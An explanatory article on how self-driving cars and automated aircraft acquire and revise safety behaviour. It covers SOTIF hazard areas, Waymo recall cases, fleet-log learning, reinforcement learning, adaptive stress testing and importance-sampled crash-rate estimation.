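# How autonomous vehicles and aircraft learn safety behaviour from past operations and simulation

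## What does it mean for a vehicle or aircraft to learn its safety behaviour?

Self-driving cars and automated aircraft make decisions that a driver or pilot would otherwise make, such as when to brake, how much room to leave and whether to continue. Engineers write some of these decisions as fixed rules. They derive others from recordings of past trips and from simulated scenarios, and they keep revising both kinds after the machines enter service. A vehicle or aircraft learns its safety behaviour when data from past trips or simulation changes how it responds to danger. Usually people at the developer do the learning, and the machine receives the result.

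On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a San Antonio road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo told the US road-safety regulator that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away but injured no one.

Almost any engineer would list flood water as a road danger, and this car's sensors did detect it, but the car had no suitable response to water on a fast road. There are too many combinations of conditions (depth, speed, darkness, a lorry close behind) for anyone to write down, and some dangers are missing from the list entirely.

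### The basic terms

A hazard is a condition or behaviour that can lead to harm. The International Organization for Standardization's road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) uses the term more narrowly, only for hazards that come from the vehicle's behaviour. Under this definition, the flood is a "triggering condition", driving on is the hazardous behaviour, and the system weakness that connects them is a "functional insufficiency". The distinction is useful to developers, who cannot change the weather but can repair the insufficiency or keep the car away from the trigger.

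A safety measure does one of those two jobs, and may be a protective behaviour, a monitor or a rule. It counts as learned if its form or settings came from data. For example, engineers might fit a braking threshold to thousands of recorded near misses instead of taking it from a handbook. An unforeseen hazard is one that did not appear in the safety analysis, training or testing.

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. ISO's scale of automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers and brakes while a human watches the road. At Level 4, the system must also handle problems without human help, but only inside its operational design domain. This domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system may operate. Waymo first responded to the San Antonio flood by narrowing that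 domain the same day through weather controls and map changes.

### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers cases where every part works as intended and the vehicle still does something dangerous, a subject ISO calls the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The cause may be a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign it leaves out, or a limit in performance, such as a sensor with too short a range. One of ISO's examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes hard on a highway.

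The standard sorts scenarios, meaning short sequences of events on the road, into four areas:

- Area 1: known and not hazardous. Engineers have examined the scenario and the vehicle handles it.
- Area 2: known and hazardous. Engineers know, for instance, that low sun blinds a camera.
- Area 3: unknown and hazardous.
- Area 4: unknown and not hazardous. The vehicle would cope, but nobody has checked.

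Engineers shrink Area 3 by discovering its scenarios through test driving, simulation or incidents in service. A discovered scenario moves into Area 2, where it remains hazardous until the engineers change the system to make it harmless or restrict the domain so that the vehicle no longer meets it. If nobody at Waymo had analysed floods on fast roads before April 2026, the company discovered that scenario through the San Antonio trip and then restricted the domain with new weather limits. Waymo gave no cause in its filing, so this account remains uncertain.

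The diagram of four areas can mislead because the size of an area shows the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, a point that *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) takes from the standard. Risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe the harm is, so a developer could find hundreds of unusual scenarios and barely reduce it.

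Nor can anyone measure Area 3 directly. According to the literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard offers 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no method for determining how large the hazardous set is. Developers fall back on statistics. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through the standard's own example, an emergency braking system that might brake for no reason and cause a collision from behind. The benchmark is human driving. Let M be the distance that all vehicles travel in a year and A the number of rear-end collisions in that year; then

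B = M / A

is the average distance between collisions, and the system should brake needlessly no more often than once per B. The model treats these events as independent and as arriving at a constant average rate (a Poisson distribution). A system that sat exactly at the limit would then have a probability of e^(−d/B) of covering a distance d without a single needless braking. To push that probability below 5 per cent, d has to reach about three times B. So if humans had one such collision per million kilometres, the developer would need about three million clean kilometres.

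That distance is for only one behaviour of one driver-assistance feature. Betschinske and colleagues note that at higher levels of automation, the same derivation gives distances too long to be feasible. They reviewed the known ways to reduce the required distance and found that all had gaps or serious shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

In *Closing the gaps*, a report on the assurance and regulation of automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) argue that the systems are so complex that some unknown triggering conditions will inevitably remain. The most persistent are unusual interactions between a vehicle's surroundings and its internal state, which are far harder to predict than glare on a lens. Burton and McDermid therefore separate robustness, the ability to cope with foreseen events, from resilience, the ability to absorb unforeseen ones. ISO 21448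 calls for developers to argue that unknown triggers are rare enough. On their reading, it does much less to make a vehicle behave tolerably when one occurs.

### Do the standard definitions fit a car with no driver?

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the legal scholar William Widen think the problem begins with how "safety" is defined. ISO 26262 defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk, and ISO 21448 adopts the same definition. In practice, according to their paper *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), the industry identifies hazards, reduces the risk of each one to a tolerable level, and deems the system safe. Human drivers used to deal with anything this process missed, but in a vehicle without a driver, the machine has to do so.

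Part of Koopman and Widen's argument is that hazards on public roads may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, with many kinds that each occur very rarely. Suppose there were 10,000 such hazards and a car met each of them once every 100 million kilometres. The car would then meet one every 10,000 kilometres, and finding and fixing a hundred of them would cut these encounters by one per cent. ISO 21448 provides for repairs after release but assumes that the risk is already acceptable on the first day, which Koopman and Widen doubt anyone can promise.

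Engineers have usually been able to declare a system safe "in a given environment" because a person enforced its operating limits; a pilot, for example, is supposed to stay out of extreme weather. A driverless car has to detect for itself that it has left its domain, and it may have no way to detect a limit that its designers never thought of. If the training images contained too few people in yellow clothing, the car may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person.

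A car can also make the street more dangerous without crashing. Robotaxis that stopped because they could not determine how to proceed got in the way of emergency crews in San Francisco, where the fire department counted 74 incidents of interference. These incidents delayed responders, though none was shown to have injured anyone. A car must also obey the law, so it may not roll through stop signs even if a study were to find that doing so reduced rear-end collisions.

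Koopman and Widen propose to define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which low overall risk is only one, and to extend safety engineering over the whole life of the system, including feedback from the field. They argue that new definitions are needed, even if the old ones could be read to cover all this, because a company under cost pressure will choose the cheapest reading a standard allows, which seems right. Setting the constraints is harder, because they come from "stakeholders", and a fire chief, a passenger and an insurer may want different ones. Koopman and Widen's account of the problem is stronger than their proposed solution, because the account rests on incidents that have already happened on public roads.

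### When the behaviour changes

If gaps will remain at release, the behaviour has to keep changing afterwards. People use "adaptation" for three quite different things, which can be distinguished by when the change happens.

The most familiar way these systems learn is through a new release, a numbered version of the software. Engineers gather recordings, retrain or rewrite part of the system away from the road, and test the result before the developer installs it across a fleet. The software does not change between releases.

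A system can also switch, while operating, between responses that engineers prepared in advance. The switch itself involves no learning, although data may have shaped the responses. Mario Trapp, who directs the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, gives examples in Fraunhofer's *The Story of Resilience, Part 4* (2023). When a car drives into a cold, foggy valley and its turn-rate sensor loses calibration, the car replaces the reading with an estimate, and the components that depend on the reading adjust to the estimate's lower quality. A shuttle moving at more than 5 km/h stops whenever pedestrians come too close. That rule would prevent it from ever setting off again in a crowd, so from standstill it follows a second rule and creeps into gaps while checking that people are paying attention and moving aside. Engineers decided beforehand that each rule carries an acceptable risk, and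 Trapp wants that judgement to stay with them.

In the remaining case, the system changes its own parameters while driving or flying, for instance by adjusting the weights of a neural network in response to what it has just encountered. The new configuration takes control before anyone has examined it.

Releases appear to be the normal form of learning in service today. The best public evidence comes from one large operator, Waymo. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described regular releases and one urgent fix outside that schedule, which reached all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. Prepared restrictions, such as Waymo's weather controls, work alongside the releases. For steering and braking, learning during operation still seems to be mostly a research subject.

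### What makes an adaptation safe

In *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Simon Diemert and Jens Weber (2022) divide a self-adapting machine into a managed system, which drives or flies, and a managing system, which monitors it and changes its settings. An "adaptation option" is a configuration the managing system could apply, and an "adaptation action" is the procedure for applying it. An option is safe if the new configuration does not lead the managed system into a hazardous state. An action is safe if carrying it out does not cause a hazard. A safe adaptation requires every option and every action to be safe. For example, a car may have two safe brake settings but still crash if it switches between them during an emergency stop.

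They then sort adaptations by what engineers can establish before the machine enters service. Their running example is a water heater, but the examples below apply the same distinctions to cars and aircraft.

| Type | What engineers know beforehand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, non-interference | The change cannot affect any safety-critical function | A robotaxi's voice interface adjusts to a passenger's accent |
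| I, static assurance | Every option is safe throughout the operating domain | A car chooses among ten following distances, each long enough for any road surface in its domain |
| II, constrained assurance | Every option is safe under stated conditions, which the system must confirm | An autopilot uses a group of control settings that is safe only within a certain band of airspeeds |
| III, dynamic assurance | Engineers cannot list the options or prove them safe in advance | An aircraft retrains, between taxi runs, the network that keeps it on the taxiway centreline |

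In the first paper, from 2022, each new Type II adaptation could only tighten the conditions under which the system might operate. A car that had adopted a braking assumption for dry roads could never return to its all-weather setting when it rained, which would make the category nearly useless for driving. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) allows a return to an earlier configuration as long as its conditions hold, and keeps the stricter version as a special case.

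With Type III, the managing system has to produce the proof of safety during operation. It has to test each candidate, perhaps in a set of simulations, add the results to the safety case (the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe), and then watch for signs that its assessment was wrong. Some uncertainty always remains because the automatic test has limits.

The type of a learned safety measure depends on what the learning can change. A learned program that only chooses among the ten following distances in the table is still Type I, because every available choice is safe and a poor one only makes the trip slower or less comfortable. The same learning method becomes Type III once it creates its own distances. The scheme has had little testing, as its inventors acknowledge, and it was tried only on the water heater in the 2022 paper. Strictly, it also leaves out the ordinary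 release, because people choose that change, not the machine. The two-part test still applies, so both the new version and the process of installing it must be safe.

### Shift, drift and regression

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it encounters in use. Diemert and Weber imagine a delivery robot that steers by the edges of the pavement. If the city paints some of those edges bright red to mark no-stopping zones, the robot may no longer detect them.

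Drift is slower. As pavements wear down and repairs bring in new materials, a detector that once fitted the city well fits it a little worse each year. Drift can also be a gradual change in the measure itself. A car that retrained repeatedly on its own recent driving might edge towards shorter following distances, with no single update large enough to alarm anyone.

A regression is a fault that a new release introduces into previously correct behaviour. Waymo's release of 20 August 2025 changed how its cars predicted the intentions of other road users. After the release, the software treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they pulled away while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA received a report of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The feature that made cars clear the way for buses existed before the release but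 had not caused this behaviour until the predictions changed.

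## How does a logged incident become a change in driving behaviour?

The school-bus fault is also an example of a repair with unusually well-documented dates. On 22 September 2025, soon after Waymo widely released the faulty software, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. The police issued no ticket. Waymo detected the event while monitoring its cars in service, according to the recall report that NHTSA published, and later identified it as the first known case of the fault. Waymo then had to work out the cause, decide what the car should have done, change the software, test it and install it in stages. The company has publicly described its general method, but not how it carried out each step in this case.

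### Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three AI systems. The Driver chooses the car's path. The Simulator produces artificial traffic for training the Driver. The Critic examines real and simulated driving and flags what looks wrong. All three are built from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, which takes in camera, lidar and radar data and predicts what other road users will do.

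Engineers first adapt the foundation model to each of the three jobs. The resulting "teacher" models are too big to run in a car or to simulate and judge hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to imitate them, a process called distillation. The student Driver runs in the car, where a separate validation layer checks every path it proposes.

Learning then runs in two loops. The inner loop runs entirely in simulation. The Driver tries an action, the Simulator computes the outcome, and the Driver receives a reward or penalty. The outer loop starts with the fleet's recordings from real roads, which show the company situations that nobody had thought to simulate. The Critic flags poor driving in the recordings, Waymo generates a better alternative, the Driver trains on it, and the Simulator and Critic test the result. The result is released only if it passes a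 safety review.

### Finding the event

A driving log is usually a stream of measurements cut into short clips. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study from Waymo's research group, used ten-second clips that record the state of the car and its surroundings 15 times a second. A little over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco produced 6.4 million training clips. Waymo's fleet now drives millions of miles a week, far more than people could watch.

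Software therefore has to choose what people look at. To do this, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on 5,600 clips that people had marked as dangerous and 80,000 marked as harmless. It estimated whether a clip would end in a collision or near miss if Waymo's planning software drove it again in simulation. They then ranked four million clips by this score and took the top 1 per cent as the hardest.

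According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, the Critic looks for breaches of traffic law and uncomfortable braking as well as danger. Complaints from riders and local communities add events to its list. Waymo argues that without a Critic, the Driver would risk "grading its own homework". But the Critic and the Driver share a parent model, and Koopman's objection to AI-generated training data, "Where's the ground truth?", also applies here (Axios, *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, 2026).

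A flag shows only that something may be wrong. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo's safety staff, explains how the company sorts the bugs that reach it. Reviewers consider the worst harm that could plausibly have followed, the root cause, the effect on the rest of the system and whether the problem is new. By the first criterion, creeping past a school bus is serious even if nobody is nearby, because a child could have stepped out.

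In the school-bus case, Waymo's engineers noticed in October that the company's cars were passing buses with extended stop arms more often than before. They analysed the increase and found that it happened because some cars had wrongly concluded they were in the way.

Labelling turns such a finding into training material. Waymo uses automatic labellers to categorise the relevant clips, while its engineers focus on the most complex cases. For a school bus, useful labels would include when the red lights began to flash, the position of the stop arm and whether the car was blocking anything. A labeller can use the whole recording, including what happened after the car made its choice.

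### Choosing a better action

The Driver also needs an example of what it should have done. In a car with a human supervisor, the supervisor sometimes provides one by taking over. A driverless robotaxi has nobody to take over, so Waymo has to generate the example, and it has published little about how it does so.

Even a human takeover is a flawed training example, because the danger has usually developed by the time the driver grabs the wheel, and the recording shows a late, sharp correction. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) addresses this by using the moments before the takeover. The researchers built a range of possible paths for each scene, some by starting the driver's correction earlier and others by varying the deployed model's own plans. They scored these with a model trained on preferences between paths, then used the scores to replace some of the original training targets with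 better ones.

Applied to 11,162 takeovers from real roads, the method raised the driving model's success rate in closed-loop tests from 70.87 to 81.60 per cent, though the model still failed almost one test in five. Copying the recorded human driving directly raised the rate only to 75.30 per cent, so more than half of the gain came from constructing a better response than the one in the log.

### Why imitation errors compound

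Engineers seldom retrain a driving model from scratch. They adjust an existing one in a stage called post-training. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines this stage by its aim, which is to make the model behave well when it is driving rather than closely match recorded data. The two aims differ because learning by imitating recorded driving has a weakness.

The simplest form of imitation learning adjusts a model until it gives a high probability to what the human did in each recorded situation. This works well in common driving situations. But a small steering error may take the car somewhere the human drivers never went, such as half a metre too close to the kerb. The model has few examples of how to recover from there, so it is more likely to make a second error, which takes the car even further from where the humans drove. *DriveZero* (2026) identifies this compounding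 of errors as a main limit of learning from human logs.

A worst case shows how fast the errors can grow. Suppose a model chooses an action ten times a second and makes one error in every 10,000 actions while its surroundings are familiar. Suppose also that after its first error, every later action is wrong. Over T actions, with an error rate of ε, the expected number of wrong actions is about

εT²/2 instead of εT.

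In ten seconds the model takes 100 actions, so the expected number of errors is about 0.5 instead of 0.01. Doubling the time quadruples the higher figure. Real systems recover from many of their errors, so their error counts fall between the results of the two formulas.

The natural remedy is to train the model on situations that its own driving leads to. But according to *Lao Siji* (2026), most post-training for end-to-end systems, in which a network turns sensor data into a driving path, still uses recorded situations.

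### Adding a reward for safety

In reinforcement learning, the model drives in simulation and experiences the results of its own actions. Lu and colleagues combined this with imitation by searching for the driving model π that maximises

J(π) = E_π[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] + λ E_D[ log π(a | s) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the policy, the rule that chooses actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it chooses action a in situation s.
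- sₜ and aₜ are the situation and the action (steering and acceleration) at step t, and Σ adds up the steps of a drive.
- R is the reward for taking that action in that situation.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Lu and colleagues set it to 0.92, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for 43 per cent of an immediate one.
- E_π is the average over simulated drives in which π chooses the actions.
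- D is the set of human recordings, and E_D is the average over the situations and actions in it.
- λ sets how much imitation counts relative to reward.

The imitation term guides the model where human examples are plentiful, and the reward guides it in rare situations. If d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, the collision part of the reward is min(d − 1, 0), which is zero at a metre or more and falls to −1 at contact. A second part penalises the car for coming within a metre of the road's edge or crossing it.

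On the hardest 1 per cent of clips, the combined method crashed or left the road in 2.59 per cent of cases, against 4.21 per cent for the best imitation method and 4.33 per cent for reinforcement learning alone. In ordinary traffic, the best imitation method failed slightly less often than the combined method (2.45 against 2.81 per cent). The combined method also covered only 88 per cent of the distance the human drivers did, so part of its safety may have come from driving more slowly.

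The reward did not include traffic law. The model had to learn rules such as stopping at red lights from the human examples, and the researchers attributed a few of its failures to this omission. Such a reward would also not teach a car to wait for a school bus if nothing was close to the car. Developers have to write such duties into the reward or teach them another way.

Reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of attempts, and simulating camera images for each one takes a lot of computation. DriveZero avoids much of this computation by first training a policy that receives the exact positions of everything around it, then using that policy to train another that uses only camera images. Waymo's foundation model also keeps a compact description of objects and lanes, partly to reduce the computation needed for simulation. Waymo says its inner loop learns on a massive scale but has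 not published how much this improves safety. *OPTED* (2026), a paper from outside Waymo, said that nobody had yet demonstrated practical reinforcement learning for end-to-end models at the scale needed for superhuman driving.

### Ten near misses in a million clips

Dangerous events are so rare that they can have almost no effect on training. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 ordinary clips and 10 near misses, and draws every clip equally often. With batches of 1,000 clips, about one batch in 100 will contain a near miss. If the model's error score averages 1 on an ordinary clip and 20 on a near miss, the near misses contribute 200 points out of 1,000,200, or 0.02 per cent. Cutting the error on ordinary clips by 0.1 per cent would reduce the total five times as much as eliminating the error on all ten near misses.

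The developer could instead sample near misses so often that they make up a tenth of the training examples. Each of the ten clips would then appear about 11,000 times as often as an ordinary one. The model might memorise them, along with their incidental details. For example, if seven of the ten happened beside a white van, it might learn to brake for white vans.

Oversampling also distorts the model's estimate of how common danger is. For example, a pedestrian might be waiting at the kerb in all ten near misses and in 1 per cent of the ordinary clips.

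| Sampling | Near misses with a waiting pedestrian | Ordinary clips with a waiting pedestrian | Apparent chance that a waiting pedestrian leads to a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every clip equally often | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Near misses a tenth of the training | about 111,000 (the same ten, repeated) | 10,000 | 92% |

A model trained the second way could treat almost every waiting pedestrian as an emergency and brake hard, raising the risk of a rear-end collision. The developer can correct the estimate by giving each repeated clip proportionally less weight, but the near misses then again contribute only 0.02 per cent. Weighting alone cannot replace a larger number of different near misses.

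Lu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. A pure imitation model trained on only the hardest 1 per cent of clips failed in 6.85 per cent of ordinary test clips, compared with 4.35 per cent for a model trained on all the clips and 3.64 per cent for one trained on the hardest 10 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the hardest 1 per cent was also a much smaller training set, with 40,000 clips. Adding the safety reward when training on that set removed most of the extra failures.

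Developers also mix old data with new to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses skills it already has. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), for example, mixed seven parts new corrective data with three parts original data. The best ratio probably depends on the model and the fault, so engineers have to test the retrained model on old situations as well as the one they want to fix.

### Testing and releasing the change

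Waymo runs an improved Driver in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the fix works. Waymo then reviews the whole release against twelve criteria, which Favarò and colleagues describe. One test puts the software into conflicts that other road users start and compares the outcome with a reference model of an alert, unimpaired driver. Another estimates collisions per million miles from real events and from simulations of what might have happened, and compares that rate with the rates for human drivers and earlier releases.

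Two further criteria, one on obeying traffic rules and the other on improper stops and delays to other vehicles, can conflict when the car meets a stopped school bus. The law requires the car to wait, while keeping traffic moving favours driving on. The 20 August release presumably passed this review, so the review can miss such a conflict. Waymo does not publish the pass marks in the paper, so outsiders cannot easily tell how close the decision was.

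Approval also covers how the release is rolled out. Waymo can install it on part of the fleet first, limit the total mileage, and allow more driving in some cities than in others. Extra monitoring during the rollout shows whether the cars behave as expected from the tests.

In the school bus case, Waymo decided on the urgent fix on 30 October and began installing it six days later, 44 days after the first known event. Police issued citations for the fault as late as 14 November, three days before the last car received the new software. Waymo said the new software no longer prioritised clearing the way for other vehicles over staying still for the bus. It did not specify whether it had retrained a model, rewritten a rule or done both. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, as The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports.

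Waymo can reduce danger sooner by restricting where its cars drive while it works on a software change. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company's safety committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until engineers could find and address the causes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). New software started reaching the cars four weeks later, on 16 June, and freeway trips began to resume on 25 June. In *ML at Waymo*, Tsui (2026) lists learning sooner from the latest driving among the main challenges at the company, along with identifying the most valuable data.

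### Fleet learning at Tesla and Wayve

Tesla learns from a much larger fleet, but with human drivers in charge. Tesla's *Article 39*, a body of evidence prepared for European regulators, describes a neural network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". The training clips include critical situations that most drivers never meet. Teslarati reported that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day and that software selects the most useful samples. Both companies therefore have to choose a few clips from an enormous supply.

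Wayve, a British developer, began on a far smaller scale. The system in its first demonstration learned to drive in a day, using reinforcement learning on camera footage and occasional corrections from a safety driver. A model trained on less than 40 hours of driving data from around Cambridge could soon drive round the block and respond to traffic lights, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*.

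Waymo maintains that nothing replaces miles without a human driver, because a driver may resolve unusual situations before the system has to deal with them. This argument favours Waymo over rivals that rely on supervised cars, but Waymo is right that once a driver takes over, the recording can no longer show whether the software would have handled the situation.

### What the logs leave out

Logs record only what the previous software encountered, in the places where people chose to use it. Tesla acknowledges, as a weakness in its crash comparisons, that weather, traffic and time of day could influence where drivers switch its system on, and that it cannot control for these factors across the fleet. The same choices also determine what the system records. If drivers turn the system off whenever snow starts to fall, the fleet will collect very little evidence of how it drives in snow. Waymo's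 restrictions also limit what it records, since a robotaxi that stays off freeways gathers no new recordings of freeway construction.

Cameras record some hazards that nobody notices. In April 2026, several Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them. If a car misses a sign, its own description of the scene may show an open road, and a critic that relies on that description could find nothing to flag. Waymo caught these events, but nobody can count the ones that both the car and the Critic missed. The clips that reach training therefore depend on what the developer already knows how to look for.

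A log also records only one version of events. Suppose a car brakes late, and engineers want to know whether changing lanes would have been better. They can move the car in a replay, but the other traffic will still move as it did in the recording. Lu and colleagues examined a sample of failures from their own tests, and 15 of the 40 from their combined method were collisions in which a replayed road user hit the car after it had departed from the recording. A real driver might have braked, so some of those failures may have been artefacts of the replay.

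The same flaw affects training, because a model can learn to avoid collisions that would never happen or to rely on gaps that would close. In *PerlAD* (2026), driving improved notably as the researchers increased the share of training scenes in which other road users reacted to the car. However, those reactions came from another learned model, and the recordings could not show how real drivers would have responded to a move the car never made.

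## How can simulation find hazards that the fleet has never met?

To simulate a manoeuvre that no car has made, a developer has to invent how other road users would respond. Simulators differ in how much invented behaviour they include.

Log replay is the type of simulation with the fewest invented details. Engineers run new software on a recorded scene and compare its choices with the original drive. Because everything in the scene really happened, replay is good for catching regressions, such as a release that no longer detects a cyclist. But the recorded traffic cannot react, so engineers can trust a replay only while the car stays close to its original path.

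In closed-loop simulation, models of drivers and pedestrians replace the recorded ones and react to the car. If the car swerves, the driver alongside may brake or fail to notice. The simulator can therefore reveal crashes that develop over several moves, including crashes that the car itself provokes. It cannot reveal hazards that depend on something it doesn't model, such as floods if it doesn't model water.

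A neural network trained on large amounts of video can generate a simulated world by producing the data that a car's sensors would collect there. Engineers can request a flood without programming one, but the water may behave wrongly even if it looks convincing.

### Searching for the likeliest crash

Crashes are about as rare in realistic simulated traffic as on real roads, so random runs are nearly all uneventful. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first applied to aircraft collision-avoidance software, trains a second program to cause crashes. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, describe a loop that works as follows:

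1. The simulator sets up a scene, such as a car approaching a pedestrian crossing.
2. A search agent chooses a disturbance, which might be a pedestrian speeding up or an error in the car's measurements.
3. The simulator applies the disturbance and the driving software responds.
4. The simulator reports how probable the disturbance was and whether a crash has occurred.
5. The agent receives a reward, and the loop returns to step 2 until the car crashes or time runs out.

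Over many runs, the agent learns by reinforcement learning which disturbances earn the most. Leaving out optional terms, the reward R is

R = 0 if the car has crashed,

R = −α − βd if time has run out without a crash,

R = log P(a) at every other step.

Here a is the disturbance, P(a) is its probability in ordinary traffic, and d is the distance by which the car missed. The numbers α and β set the penalty for failing to cause a crash. Because α is very large, even a very unlikely crash scores better than no crash. Among crashes, the total depends on the sum of the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities. That sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so the most likely crash gets the best score.

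Suppose α is 10,000, and the log-likelihoods of the disturbances add up to −20 in one crash and −35 in another. The first crash scores higher because it is e^15, or about three million, times as likely. A run that ends safely scores below −10,000, even if its disturbances total only −2.

This reward does not measure severity. A light bump and a fatal impact both score 0 at the moment of contact. To make the search favour severe crashes, engineers have to count only hard impacts as failures or add a term for impact speed.

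Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried the method on a simulated car approaching a crossing at 25 mph. For each pedestrian, the agent chose six numbers per step: two for the person's acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of position and velocity. The researchers assumed that people usually hold a steady course, so the agent lost points for every swerve or change of pace. It also lost 10,000 points for a run without a collision, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end, so it learned early on to bring the two together.

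The driving software reacted only to people who were already in the road. When the pedestrian started four metres from the centre of the car's lane, the agent found a collision with a penalty of only 1.7 points, because the pedestrian hardly had to do anything except keep walking. The clear remedy was for the car to track people before they step off the kerb. When the pedestrian started two metres away, the lowest penalty the agent found for a collision was 62 points, and the pedestrian had to turn towards the car. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for that collision and could not use it to improve the software. They had counted every collision as a failure, but concluded that only collisions for which the car is responsible should count. Applying that definition requires a formal model of blame.

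The driving model in that experiment was deliberately simple. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test scene, a car cuts in front of the truck, and the search agent adds errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. With random errors, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs, while a simple academic driving model crashed in 40.1 per cent of its runs. The trained agent made the truck crash in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs.

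That percentage measures how good the agent is at causing crashes, not how often the truck would crash on a road. The agent is also prone to "mode collapse", in which it keeps producing the same pattern of crash. Warner and colleagues therefore tried a second method, which repeatedly retrains a generative model on the most dangerous 30 per cent of the error patterns it has produced. This caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and much more likely under the error model. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to stop in time. The other five were caused by faults in the planner, which engineers could fix.

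The likelihoods depend on assumed sensor errors. Warner and colleagues drew these errors from a bell curve that widens with distance, rather than measuring them on real sensors. They treated the curve as the worst that a specification would permit, so a sensor that meets the specification should do no worse. But they acknowledge that real errors can be skewed, and it is less certain that such a bound covers errors of a different shape.

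### From one crash to a crash rate

A car's overall crash rate cannot be worked out from its most likely crash alone, because thousands of less likely crashes may together be more probable. Importance sampling can estimate the overall rate from simulations that make crashes artificially common.

Let x stand for everything random in a run, P(x) for its probability in ordinary traffic, and I(x) for the outcome, which is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The crash probability p is the sum over all possible runs:

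p = Σ P(x) I(x)

Now let q(x) be the probability of the same run in traffic that engineers have made more dangerous. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ q(x) · [P(x) / q(x)] · I(x)

This is an average over runs in the dangerous traffic, with each crash multiplied by the weight W(x) = P(x)/q(x). If the altered traffic makes a certain crash 10,000 times as common, each occurrence counts as a ten-thousandth of a crash. With n such runs, the estimate is

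p̂ = (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) I(xᵢ)

Suppose the true crash probability, p, is one in a million per scenario, and a developer wants a standard error of 10 per cent of p. In ordinary traffic, the relative standard error after n scenarios is √((1 − p)/(np)), or very nearly 1/√(np). It reaches 10 per cent when np is 100, which means about 100 crashes in 100 million scenarios. In altered traffic with equal weights, the developer still needs about 100 crashes, but they occur much sooner.

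| | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that crash | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Runs needed for about 100 crashes | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Estimated crash probability | 100 / 100,000,000 = 1 in a million | 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000 = 1 in a million |

For a given share of crashing runs, the error is smallest when every crash has the same weight, because the estimate then varies only with the number of crashes. If some crashes counted far more than others, the estimate would also depend on which ones happened to occur. The weights are equal when the altered traffic makes every kind of crash more common by the same factor, so that the mix of crashes stays natural. In a perfect test, every run would crash with a weight of one in a million, and a single run would give the exact crash rate, but the developer would already need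 to know that rate to build the test.

Bad weights can distort the estimate without any visible sign of error. Suppose half of the true risk comes from cars cutting in and half from lorries shedding their loads. The altered traffic produces cut-in crashes in 1 per cent of runs, each with a weight of 0.00005, but produces shed-load crashes only once in a million runs, each with a weight of 0.5. In 10,000 runs there is a 99 per cent chance that no load falls. The developer then sees about 100 crashes, calculates a standard error of 10 per cent, and reports half of the true risk. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, a single shed load raises the estimate to about 50 times the true risk. If the altered traffic contains no lorries at all, the estimate omits half the risk however many runs the developer adds.

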